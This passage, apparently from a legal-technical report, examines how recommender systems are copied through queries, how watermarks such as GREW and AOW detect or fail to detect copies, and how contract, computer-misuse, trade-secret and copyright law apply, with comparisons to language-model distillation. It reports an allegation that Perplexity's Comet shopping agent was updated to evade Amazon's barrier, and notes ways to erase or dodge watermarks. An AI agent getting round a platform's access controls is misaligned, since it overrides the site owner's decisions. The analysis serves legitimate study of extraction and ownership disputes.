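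Zhang and Chen tested GRO on BERT4Rec, using 100-item lists and 3,000 autoregressive histories, and compared it with shuffling or reversing the lists. On two MovieLens datasets, GRO preserved the target's accuracy best and produced the least accurate copy. On Steam, shuffling and reversing reduced the target's accuracy slightly less than GRO did. However, the copies made under those two defences came close to the target's accuracy or exceeded it, while GRO reduced the copy's accuracy substantially. The experiments measured the copies' accuracy, not their agreement with the target, so they don't show whether GRO hinders a transfer attack. GRO's student model also learns with much the same ranking loss as the 2021 attack, and a copyist who uses a different loss might lose less accuracy.

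How much GRO worsens recommendations for customers varies by dataset. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Recommender Systems*, measured this by ranking the hidden item against the whole catalogue. GRO reduced the target's Recall@10 from 20.2% to 18.1% on MovieLens-1M, about the same relative loss as replacing one item in ten at random. On Steam, Recall@10 fell only from 19.93% to 19.87%.

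### Hiding a mark in the rankings

A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets an owner recognise a model's output or a copy trained on it. Zhou and colleagues published GREW, the Green-Red scheme for recommenders, in April 2026. It uses a secret key to divide the catalogue into green and red items, then gives green items a small advantage in the ranking. The division changes with each user's history, so the recommender does not favour the same items for everyone.

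The program first uses the key to generate a random direction $v$, and computes a coordinate $c_i$ for each item from the item's vector $e_i$, which has $d$ numbers. It then combines the coordinate with a number $\hat{s}$ between 0 and 1 that depends on the key and the user's history:

$$c_i=\frac{e_i\cdot v}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad h_i=\left|\sin\big(2\pi(c_i+\hat{s})\big)\right|$$

An item is green if $h_i$ is at most 0.5, which is true about a third of the time. Similar items have similar coordinates, so they usually get the same colour. For one history, most thrillers might be green and most comedies red.

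The boost applies only to green items that already score near the top, and it shrinks when the model scores certain items far above the rest. For example, if two thrillers score 3.10 and 3.05 and only the lower one is green, a boost of 0.1 would swap their order, and few customers would mind.

To test a suspect model, the owner submits many histories, collects the lists and uses the key to count the green items. If $\hat{p}$ is the green share among $N$ recommended items and $\gamma$ is the share expected without a watermark, the test statistic is

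$$Z=\frac{\hat{p}-\gamma}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)/N}}$$

Zhou and colleagues claim ownership when $Z$ exceeds 4, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests if every item's colour were independent. With 6,040 MovieLens users, 20 items each and an expected green share of 33%, the owner would expect about 39,860 green items by chance and would need roughly 650 more to claim ownership.

The mark reduces accuracy only slightly in most cases. On MovieLens-1M, Recall@10 fell from 20.30% to 20.25% for BERT4Rec, from 27.23% to 27.19% for SASRec and from 27.56% to 26.29% for NARM. On Steam, Recall@10 changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. But the boost needs careful tuning. When Zhou and colleagues limited it to the top 30 items, BERT4Rec's Recall@10 on MovieLens-1M fell to 9.72%.

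### False accusations

Zhou and colleagues used the 2021 method to extract watermarked BERT4Rec and SASRec models. The copies had $Z$ scores of 5.1 and 6.5, both above 4, so the watermark appears to survive copying. It also made the copies worse, reducing SASRec's Agreement@10 from 0.424 to 0.326.

But the test may also flag models that are not copies. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, but they counted green items in the lists of three unmarked models. The last column below gives the results of applying their formula to those counts, with an expected share of 33%.

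| Model | Green share, marked | Green share, unmarked | Z score, unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT4Rec | 45.0% | 29.9% | −22.8 |
| SASRec | 58.7% | 33.9% | 6.9 |
| NARM | 54.9% | 32.2% | −2.9 |

The unmarked SASRec model would fail the test, scoring higher than either extracted copy. If the formula were sound, unmarked models would almost always score between −3 and 3. Zhou and colleagues report far higher scores for their marked models, such as 182 for SASRec, but those figures match a comparison with the same model before marking. An owner has no such baseline for somebody else's model.

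The formula treats the recommended items as independent, but GREW is designed to give similar items the same colour, and recommendation lists are full of similar items. If 20 thrillers on a list usually share a colour, they provide little more evidence than one thriller. If each list provided only as much evidence as two independent items, the standard error would be about three times as large, and the copied SASRec model's score would drop from 6.5 to about 2.

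The mark that survives extraction is also weak. If the test again covered 120,800 items, scores of 5.1 and 6.5 mean that the green share was less than one percentage point above the baseline, compared with 15 and 25 points in the marked originals.

*From Essence to Defense* (2025) reports a similar problem with watermarks for services that sell text embeddings, the vectors that represent a text's meaning. When a scheme chose the marked region by meaning and used one fixed mark, even a model without the watermark showed a statistically significant difference between the marked and unmarked regions.

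An owner could make the GREW test more reliable by repeating it on the suspect model with thousands of wrong keys. If the real key's score does not stand out from the rest, the test gives no evidence of copying. The owner could also compare the score with those of independent models trained on similar data.

### A memorised sequence

AOW, a watermarking scheme from a 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues, makes a recommender memorise one very unlikely sequence of items. To build the sequence, the owner trains an ordinary model, gives it a single item, and adds one of the 100 items the model scores lowest. The owner repeats this until the sequence has, for instance, five items. The owner then adds copies of the sequence to the training data (604 for MovieLens-1M) and trains a new model. To test a suspect model, the owner enters the start of the sequence and checks whether the model predicts the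 next item.

AOW also survives extraction if the sequence is short. With a five-item sequence on MovieLens-1M, the copy ranked the correct next item first only 26% of the time but always in the top five. With a 20-item sequence, the copy ranked the correct item in the top ten only 11% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues compare the 26% with 95.9% for GREW, but the two figures measure different things. The 26% is the share of correct predictions, while the 95.9% is one minus the probability of seeing so many green items by chance. That probability is therefore about 4%, which is far too high to meet their own threshold. However, this result counts only the first item on each list, and the evidence is stronger when the first 20 are counted.

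They also argue that short sequences provide little statistical evidence. This is fair for a two-item sequence, which gives only one prediction. A five-item sequence gives four, and an unrelated model that ranked items at random would have about a seven in 100 billion chance of placing the next item in its top ten all four times.

AOW's main weakness is that the sequence looks strange. A simple detector based on item popularity and unusual transitions flagged every AOW sequence, so the operator of a suspect model could refuse to answer the test. GREW's test uses ordinary histories instead. Further training can also erase AOW. On the larger MovieLens-20M dataset, fine-tuning on generated histories equal to 20% of the original data reduced the top-ten rate for a five-item sequence from 100% to 23%, but also made the model's recommendations much worse.

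### What a positive test proves

An owner might also cheat. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) showed that accusers can search for inputs that make an independent model appear stolen, and the attack worked on Amazon's Rekognition image-recognition service. With GREW, a dishonest owner could try different keys until one gave a high score. This might not take long, given how far the unmarked models' scores were from zero.

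Registering the key before any dispute would prevent this. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes a process in which a developer registers evidence of ownership with a third-party verifier. If two people claim the same model, the later registration is invalid. The paper also notes that the law has no mature provisions for such a verifier.

With a registered key and a reliable error rate, a positive test would be good evidence that the suspect model learned from the marked recommender's output. A shop might have bought its model from a contractor who did the copying. The copying could also be lawful, since a licensed partner's model or an invited auditor's surrogate would test positive too. The mark doesn't show who sent the queries or on what terms, so the owner would need access logs and contracts to establish those facts.

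The test also does not show that anybody took the platform's customer records. To show that, an owner could mark the records themselves, as *Data Watermarking for Sequential Recommender Systems* (2024) proposes for whole datasets and for individual users' data. This could help to distinguish a leaked database from copying through queries, provided that the mark does not also pass into the recommender's lists.

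## When querying breaks a contract or a computer-misuse law

Whether a copyist had permission to collect a recommender's lists depends on their agreement with the platform and how they got past any barriers. Contract law covers the agreement, and in the United States the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, covers the barriers. Many copyists would break a contract without breaking the CFAA.

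### What users agree to

A platform's terms of service are a contract with anyone who accepts them, usually by opening an account. Amazon's terms ban automated tools such as "data mining, robots", according to The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity’s Comet agent*. A program that clicks on products to create thousands of fake browsing histories would break that ban, regardless of why its owner wanted the recommendations.

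*You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* (Jenkins, 2026) describes the broader terms of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Users may not scrape the service, reverse engineer it, access it by automated means or bypass its protective measures. They also may not use it to build competing products, which includes using it to "develop or train" AI models. A separate policy bans "fraudulent, abusive or predatory practices", which presumably include fake accounts.

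A ban on training covers some people whom a ban on automated tools would miss. Someone who pays a team to collect a shop's recommendation lists by hand, then trains a rival recommender on them, might comply with the ban on automated tools but would break the ban on training.

Winning a contract claim may not help the owner much. Hulse, Newby and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, consider it unclear whether the owner could recover lost profits or stop the copyist from using the finished model. Courts can order someone to stop a breach when money would not repair the harm, but they rarely do so in contract cases.

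The owner might also claim trespass to chattels, which is interference with someone else's property. eBay used this claim in 2000 against Bidder's Edge, which searched eBay's auctions automatically. The claim usually requires some harm to the computer's performance, and collecting lists at the slow pace used for *Reverse Attack* would put no noticeable load on a large shop's servers.

### Who the terms bind

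A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Tiwari, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in November 2026, points out that a competitor could send queries through an intermediary, or buy the answers from a data broker, without breaching any contract of its own. If 5,000 shoppers sold their recommendation lists to a broker and a rival shop trained a surrogate on them, the platform could act against the shoppers and perhaps the broker, but the rival would never have agreed to the platform's terms.

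In September 2026, people began to shop on Amazon through Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service, so Amazon blocked Muse. Shoppers saw a notice that access "by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon objected that Muse does not identify itself, seems to store customers' login details and scrapes account data, and that such agents bypass its personalised pages and show products without regard to the shopper's history. Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon's complaints are about Meta, but the Conditions of Use are an agreement with the shopper, and Meta is not a party to them, as Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) points out.

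Websites can also publish a robots.txt file, which lists the programs they want to keep out. Amazon uses its file to ask 99 named programs to stay off the entire site, and all others to stay out of the cart, sign-in and account pages. The file leaves product pages open to those other programs. Amazon can't list Muse by name, because Muse browses as the customer. Programs can also ignore the file, because it doesn't block them. An unnamed program that read only the related products on Amazon's product pages would seem to comply with the file, but its owner might still be breaking the Conditions of Use.

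### Gates that are up or down

The CFAA forbids obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. A company that sues under it must also show a loss of at least $5,000 (Wilson Sonsini, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026). The cost of investigating an intrusion counts towards this amount, but sales lost to a rival's copy probably don't, because the Act counts lost revenue only when it results from an interruption of service.

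The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police officer, had used his valid login to look up a number plate for money. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a computer system, or a particular area of it, whatever their reasons. So Van Buren had broken his department's rules but not the Act. The law firm Proskauer reports that the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied similar reasoning in 2025 to employees who broke workplace rules on computer use.

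On this reading, a shopper with a genuine account who requests thousands of lists to train a rival recommender has passed through an open gate for a purpose the owner dislikes. But the Supreme Court did not decide whether a gate has to be technical, such as a password, or whether a contract can be one. If a contract can, many breaches of terms would again be computer offences. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, had already held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the computer-misuse law.

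In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit concluded that hiQ, which scraped public LinkedIn profiles, was probably not accessing them without authorisation, because anyone with a web browser could see them. The same reasoning should protect someone who collects "customers also viewed" lists from product pages that a shop shows to visitors who have not logged in. However, a district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through contractors who used false identities.

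### False credentials

Personal recommendations usually require a login, and copying them at scale takes many accounts. The closest ruling on false sign-ups is *USA v. Cuomo* (2025), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York.

Guy Cuomo helped to run a business that found out where debtors worked. New York's website for unemployment benefits let anyone open an account with a name and a working email address. A user who started a claim and entered someone's valid social security number and address could then see that person's work history. Cuomo and his staff started false claims with debtors' details and sold each employer's name for about $90. They used a virtual private network to disguise where their connections came from after states blocked their internet addresses, and looked up answers in a commercial database after states added more identity questions.

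Cuomo argued that the site had no gate, since any member of the public could open an account. The court replied that the work records were in a separate area behind an identity check, and that bypassing such a check is entering without authorisation. Because this gate was in the software, the court did not need to decide whether a contract can be a gate.

Opening 5,000 shop accounts under invented names to copy a recommender is closer to Cuomo's email sign-up than to his use of social security numbers. The shop gives a personal list of recommendations to anyone with an email address, and the invented shoppers have no private records to expose. The CFAA claim would be stronger against a copyist who defeated a check of phone numbers or identity documents, and clearest against one who used hijacked accounts. Breaking into someone's account to pollute their history would raise the same CFAA problem.

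A copyist also faces more legal risk after the platform has told them to stop. In *Power Ventures*, Facebook users willingly shared their passwords with a company that collected their data, but the Ninth Circuit held that the company's access was without authorisation once it continued after a cease-and-desist letter (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). Attempts to hide may also count against the copyist. Proskauer discusses a scraping case in which the court considered how false email addresses and changing internet addresses might bear on an intent to defraud.

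### Software that acts in a customer's account

A copyist could avoid opening accounts by having real customers collect the lists, for example by installing a browser extension that records their recommendations. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading case on software of this kind, although it concerns shopping, not copying.

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer and includes an AI assistant that shops for the user. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on what to click. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's claim that it put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. Amazon sued in November 2025. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*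 (2026) reports that a district court ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026 because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had.

The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August 2026. It found that only the user's browser contacts Amazon's servers, so the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help. The assistant could not break the law, because the CFAA applies to people and an assistant is a tool. The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's reading, shoppers might have faced criminal charges for letting an assistant into their own accounts.

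The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges saying they do not "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" or decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. They add in a footnote that Amazon can still use its terms of service to control what its users do. Eric Goldman, who runs the blog where McCarthy's post appeared, points out that Amazon might therefore pursue its customers instead.

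Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case on 18 August, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that, in Constantin's account, relies more on contract law than on hacking law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon can show that those servers contacted Amazon's directly, it would remove the main ground for the August ruling.

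*Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November, the district judge suggested a claim about Perplexity's own employees might be viable. Employees who try out a product in Amazon's store are accessing the store themselves, so the reasoning about customers may not protect Perplexity from that claim. On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

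The August ruling suggests that a company copying a recommender accesses the platform's computers if its own staff run the accounts, but not if it only receives lists from willing customers. Those customers may still be in breach of their own agreements, and the platform could try to sue the company for encouraging them, since the Ninth Circuit did not rule on such claims.

### The main ways to collect a recommender's lists

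The table applies these cases to someone copying a recommender in the United States. No court has ruled on such a case, so the entries are estimates.

| How the copyist gets the lists | Contract | CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Reads related-item lists on open pages | Breach only if the copyist accepted terms that forbid it | Probably no violation (*hiQ*) |
| Runs a program in their own account | Breach if the terms ban automation or training | Probably no violation (*Van Buren*) |
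| Opens thousands of accounts under invented names | Very likely a breach | Uncertain, but more likely a violation if the platform checks identity (*Cuomo*) |
| Carries on after a block and a cease-and-desist letter | Very likely a breach | Probably a violation (*Power Ventures*) |
| Logs in to strangers' accounts | Breach if the copyist also accepted the terms | Violation (*Cuomo*) |
| Receives lists that customers chose to share | Customers may be in breach, but not the copyist | Probably no violation by the copyist (*Amazon v. Perplexity*) |

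A large extraction of personal lists would probably involve invented accounts, where the CFAA is least certain.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

A 2013 European Union directive requires member states to criminalise intentionally entering a computer system without right by breaking a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. This resembles the American idea of a gate. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is potentially wider because it covers anyone who seeks access to a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised, even if they break no security measure. A letter telling a copyist to stop could therefore be important evidence in a British court.

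European contract law gives platforms some help. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), a price-comparison site had taken flight data from Ryanair's website after accepting its terms. The EU's Court of Justice held that EU database law does not prevent a website from restricting, by contract, the use of data that the law leaves unprotected. But Jenkins thinks it debatable whether terms like Anthropic's would pass the EU's rules on unfair contract terms. Those rules protect consumers, so a rival business that copied a recommender could not rely on them. Jenkins adds that restrictions which make it harder to use competing services together deserve closer scrutiny when the provider has a lot of market power.

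### The dispute over copying language models

The closest current dispute is over the distillation of language models. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate way to train models but says these campaigns broke its terms.

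The US government responded in April with a White House memorandum warning of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models. That month, members of the House of Representatives introduced H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which proposes sanctions, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to advance it. In August, senators introduced the BLADE (Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts) Act. Tiwari reports that neither bill had left committee by November. In September, three US security agencies issued an advisory describing distillation by six Chinese companies as a national security threat.

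The argument for calling this theft starts from the cost of building a model. A company may spend billions on research and data, while a rival that trains on its answers can get similar abilities much faster and more cheaply. Hulse and colleagues ask what would keep developers investing if others could distil the results. A rival using thousands of coordinated accounts also learns far more about the model's behaviour than an ordinary customer could with one. Tiwari objects to the method and scale even when every account is genuine and paid for, and wants Congress to write a narrow law against systematic extraction meant to replicate a competitor's model.

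Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, replies that the wrong is evading limits on access, not learning from the answers. The distiller never obtains the model's weights or code, and any account holder can get the same kind of answers. Calling every breach of terms theft would leave the word with no limit. AI companies also learn from one another and from other people's work. At a trial in 2026, Elon Musk acknowledged that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally do this to each other.

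Sokhansanj therefore recommends that companies detect suspicious accounts, cut them off and share what they learn. Prosecutors could then use the CFAA against people who get back in with false accounts or borrowed credentials, as in *Cuomo*. Sokhansanj also doubts that distillation explains the Chinese companies' progress, because DeepSeek, which drew by far the fewest exchanges of the three, makes some of China's most powerful models.

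The trade-secrets lawyer Sarah Tishler told The New York Times in June that it is "not clear" whether distillation is illegal, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* (2026). She added that American courts would struggle to reach conduct in China. Copyright and trade secret claims raise separate problems, which depend on what the copy contains.

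Sokhansanj's position seems the better starting point for the law on access, because it depends on what the copyist did to get in, which a court can usually establish from logs. But Tiwari has found a gap in it. A distiller who pays for access, stays within the limits and never loses an account has not evaded any access controls, even if the terms forbid training.

### What carries over to recommenders

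This gap is smaller for recommenders. AI companies sell answers to almost any question, so a distiller can be a paying customer. A film service or shop does not normally sell recommendations for invented viewing or purchase histories, so a copyist usually has to pretend to be many customers or recruit real ones. Sokhansanj would target that sort of pretence, though a platform that asks only for an email address may struggle to show that it restricted access.

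The smaller scale of the copying makes enforcement harder. Anthropic's figures work out at nearly 700 exchanges per account. Extracting 250,000 lists would take less than 2% of the 16 million exchanges in those figures, and if the copyist used a separate account for each 50-item history, each account would make only 50 clicks. A platform might never notice this, and so never block the accounts or send a letter. The copyist then wouldn't have carried on after a warning, as the defendant did in *Power Ventures*. An owner who wants to rely on the CFAA therefore has a practical reason to check who is opening accounts.

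Neither bill would help an American shop whose American rival copied its recommender, because both cover only foreign adversaries and entities of concern. The shop would probably have to rely on its terms of service and would need to show that the rival or its staff had accepted them.

The case for tolerating distillation also depends on its benefits to competition and open research. That case is stronger for a new shop that wants to offer good recommendations than for a seller who builds a surrogate to plan fake reviews. But after *Van Buren*, the CFAA treats the two alike if they gained access in the same way. The seller's purpose would matter under other laws, such as those against fraud, and usually only once the seller had begun the manipulation.

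## When the copy itself infringes a right

Copyright, trade secrets and similar rights bind everyone, including a rival that never accepted the platform's terms of service. But the platform has to show that the rival took something the law protects, and it is not clear that a rival who saw only ranked lists did.

Suppose a rival shop wants to recommend beauty products as well as a larger shop does. Its program opens accounts under invented names, clicks through 5,000 invented histories of 50 products each, and saves about 250,000 ranked lists. The rival trains a SASRec surrogate on the lists and uses it in its own shop, without ever seeing the larger shop's code, parameters or customer records. If the copy were as close to the original as the one Yue and colleagues made from the Beauty data, about 36% of its top ten recommendations would also be in the original's top ten.

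### What the trade secret would be

US federal law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A compilation of public information can qualify, according to *Trade Secret—Defined*, a Ninth Circuit model jury instruction.

The owner then has to show misappropriation, which usually means that the rival got the secret by improper means. The U.S. Code (2021) defines improper means to include theft, misrepresentation and electronic espionage, but not reverse engineering, which is studying a product to learn how it works.

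The larger shop's parameters and customer records are probably trade secrets. Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, writes that the weights of leading language models easily meet the legal test. But the rival has neither the parameters nor the records, so the shop would have to claim a less definite secret, namely what its model has learned about which products suit which histories.

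The rival would answer that it learned this by reverse engineering. Tishler sees a difference, because a company that takes apart a competitor's product is studying something the competitor chose to sell, whereas the owner of a hosted model has released only the model's answers. That argument is not very convincing, because watching how a machine responds to different inputs is also a way of studying it, and is less intrusive than taking it apart.

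European law is more explicit. The chapter *Acquisition, use and disclosure of trade secrets* in the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive allows people to learn a secret by "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product that is available to the public, or of one they lawfully possess if no valid duty stops them. A recommender on an open website seems to count as available to the public, unless a court decides that a service running on someone else's computers is not a "product or object". Jenkins sees no obvious reason to treat questioning a public AI service differently from other reverse engineering, though she notes that a contract can restrict it.

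The rival weakens its legal position by using false accounts. The directive also makes it unlawful to acquire a secret by conduct contrary to honest commercial practices, and a court might well decide that inventing thousands of customers meets that description.

The shop would still have trouble calling its lists secret. Jenkins thinks it "a bit of a stretch" to call outputs secret when thousands of users can see them. Personal recommendations are slightly different because each list goes to one account, but anyone who clicked on the same products would probably get a similar list. An owner can also give up a secret by publishing it. X, for example, could hardly claim its feed's scoring weights as a secret after releasing them in August 2026.

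### Compulife and the insurance quotes

The most useful precedent for the shop is a dispute over life insurance quotes. Compulife keeps an encrypted database of insurers' rates, some of which are not public, and lets anyone get quotes from it for free on a website. A group of competitors hired a hacker to collect the quotes. One of the competitors, Binyomin Rutstein, later asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. His *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2024) describes more than 800,000 automated requests in four days, all from a single internet address. The trial court estimated that the competitors took between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes, which they used on their own websites.

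The trial judge rejected the trade secret claim over the scraping because anyone could get a quote. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, disagreed in *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman* (2020). The judges accepted that a single quote is not a secret, but reasoned that someone who takes enough quotes must at some point have taken the database. They added that Compulife had given the public permission to collect "as many quotes as is humanly possible", and that using a program to collect far more might be improper.

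They compared this with a 1970 case in which photographers flew over a DuPont chemical plant to learn how the company made methanol. The photographers argued that they had broken no aviation rule and had not trespassed, but the court still considered their method improper.

After a second trial, the same appeals court upheld the finding of misappropriation in *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* (Brasher, 2024). The competitors owed about $184,000 in compensation and twice that in punitive damages.

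### Should the ruling cover recommendation lists?

Compulife's quotes resemble a recommender's ranked lists. According to the petition, the website showed customers only quotes that the software calculated from the insurers' rates, never the rates themselves. The court therefore decided that people who had seen only outputs had acquired the hidden data behind them. The larger shop would need a court to reach the same conclusion about its recommender.

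The rival also collected far more lists than one person reasonably could. At ten seconds a list, 250,000 lists would take someone 87 eight-hour days. The rival's invented names might count as misrepresentation, which is an improper means whatever the scale. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit thought a competitor's email that misled Compulife about his connection with a licensed customer could plausibly be described as misrepresentation.

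Tishler believes a court applying *Compulife* could easily find that large-scale distillation is misappropriation. Sokhansanj considers this very unlikely under current law, because *Compulife* involved a proprietary database and copied software code. Brasher did stress that the hacker's program had to copy the order of Compulife's code to get the quotes. But this distinction may not help the rival shop much, because a program that requests lists by imitating the original shop's web pages would also have to use the names and formats in those pages, although one that clicks through the site in a browser would not.

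Tiwari also points out that a company that pays for access to a language model has express permission to send queries, whereas Compulife's competitors went beyond an implied permission. The rival had only the shop's general invitation to browse, so its position is closer to that of Compulife's competitors.

One argument against extending the ruling is that the judges never considered reverse engineering, because the competitors did not raise it, whereas the rival certainly would. The petition also argues that scraping public data is lawful, and that the federal statute's definition of improper means excludes every lawful means of acquisition.

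The distinction between a person and a program is also awkward, because a rival could build the same surrogate by hiring 100 people to click through the histories. Each would need about seven hours, which seems to be within the limit of what is humanly possible. The petition asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a program can break trade secret law by doing what people may lawfully do by hand, but the Court declined to hear the case in February 2025, as WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2025) reports. McCarthy's *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring* (2020) notes that the initial *Compulife* decision was the first from a federal appeals court in more than five years to widen liability for scraping.

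The strongest objection is probably that the rival took too little. Each Compulife quote gives the price for one type of customer, so a competitor with millions of quotes can supply many of the same prices as Compulife's database. But a catalogue of 54,542 beauty products allows almost three billion histories of two products, so 250,000 lists cover a tiny fraction of what the recommender could produce. The surrogate has to estimate the rest, and nearly two thirds of its top ten recommendations would differ from the original's.

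Brasher accepted that nobody knew what percentage of the database the competitors had taken, and relied partly on Compulife's falling sales to conclude that they had taken enough. For the larger shop, unusually similar lists from the two models would be more relevant evidence than lost sales, because a rival that had built a good recommender independently would also take customers.

The shop's claim therefore seems arguable in the Eleventh Circuit but weak elsewhere, and the defence of reverse engineering might defeat it even there.

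If the claim succeeded, everyone who took part could be liable for the full amount. Rutstein was liable for all the damages along with the others, although he had mainly let his father use his insurance licence and registered the websites in his name. A contractor who built the surrogate and the shop that ordered it would be in a similar position. A shop that later bought the finished surrogate would usually be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that somebody had used improper means to make it.

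### Copyright in the software and its behaviour

To win a copyright case, an owner must show that it holds a valid copyright and that the other side copied original parts of the work. Courts leave out anything that copyright does not protect before they compare the two works. In *Compulife*, for example, the competitors had copied 84% of the lines of code, but only 27 of the 347 lines contained elements that the trial court considered protectable. The appeals court told the trial court to also consider whether the arrangement of the code as a whole was protectable.

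The rival in the example has copied none of the larger shop's code. It wrote or downloaded its own software and trained it to behave similarly. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, makes the same point about language models, comparing distillation to a student who takes notes at a professor's public lectures and later builds a course from them. American copyright does not cover systems or methods of operation, which is why a court in *Lotus v. Borland* refused to protect a spreadsheet program's menu of commands.

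The leading European case is *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012). SAS sells software for statistical analysis, and its customers write programs in the SAS language. World Programming studied the software under licence, without seeing the source code, and wrote a substitute that could run those programs. The EU's Court of Justice held that copyright does not protect a program's functionality, because protecting it would let one company monopolise ideas. But in the United States, an appeals court upheld a verdict that World Programming had broken its licence.

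A surrogate also reproduces functionality without the code, so the case supports the rival. SAS had a stronger argument than the shop would, because World Programming tried to match SAS's results exactly, while the surrogate only approximates the shop's lists.

*Exceptions to the restricted acts*, an article of the European Union's software directive, also lets people who have the right to use a copy of a program "observe, study or test" it to find the ideas behind it. The rival has no copy of the recommender, so it may not be able to rely on this article. It probably doesn't need to, because sending clicks to a website does not copy the program that responds to them.

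### Copyright in the lists

The rival copied the lists themselves in full to train the surrogate, so the shop would do better to claim that the lists are original works.

American copyright law requires a work to have a human author. Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture that he said his AI system had made on its own, and an appeals court ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Tiwari reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. In the shop, software ranks a moisturiser third and a sunscreen fourth for a customer. No person chooses that order, and often only the customer sees it.

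The shop could reply that its engineers are the authors, because they chose the training data, the objective and the business rules. Copyright can protect a selection or arrangement of facts, and the Eleventh Circuit has recognised that the arrangement of yacht listings in a guide to used boats could qualify. *Thaler* does not fully resolve this argument, because Thaler named the machine as the only author and the court did not have to decide how much human involvement is enough. But the engineers did not arrange any particular list. They designed a method of making lists, which copyright does not protect.

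### How the lists differ from ROSS's headnotes

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on whether AI training is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. ROSS Intelligence wanted to sell a rival search tool that answered legal questions with passages from existing judgments. It hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with four to six judgments. The contractor used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions.

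The court found the headnotes original because editors had used judgement in choosing which points to summarise and how to word them, as the National Law Review's *Headnote to Self* explains. It then rejected ROSS's fair use defence, even though ROSS's users never saw the headnotes. ROSS had copied whole headnotes to build a competing product, although it could have worked from the judgments, which are free. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* reports that the court found harm to both Westlaw's business and a developing market for headnotes as training data.

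ROSS's memos resemble the rival shop's training data. According to Mondaq, they paired each question with passages labelled by how well they answered it, much as the rival paired each history with a ranked list. But the protected writing in the memos was in the questions. The rival made up its own histories, partly by picking items from the shop's ranked lists, and a computer produced those lists, so neither the histories nor the lists contain the human judgement that made the headnotes original.

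If a court nevertheless found ranked lists original, *ROSS* would make it hard for the rival to claim fair use. The rival's purpose is commercial, and its surrogate does the same job as the original. The lists are mostly factual, which would help the rival, but that factor also favoured ROSS and did not outweigh the others. The rival copied the lists whole, although it could have trained a recommender on public reviews. The shop could also argue that it lost the chance to sell its lists as training data.

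The rival also could not argue, as companies training language models can, that its system generates original expression. The National Law Review reports that the court distinguished ROSS's tool from AI systems that can generate such expression, whose training may be more transformative. A surrogate only ranks another company's products, so the rival's copyright defence depends heavily on the lists having no human author.

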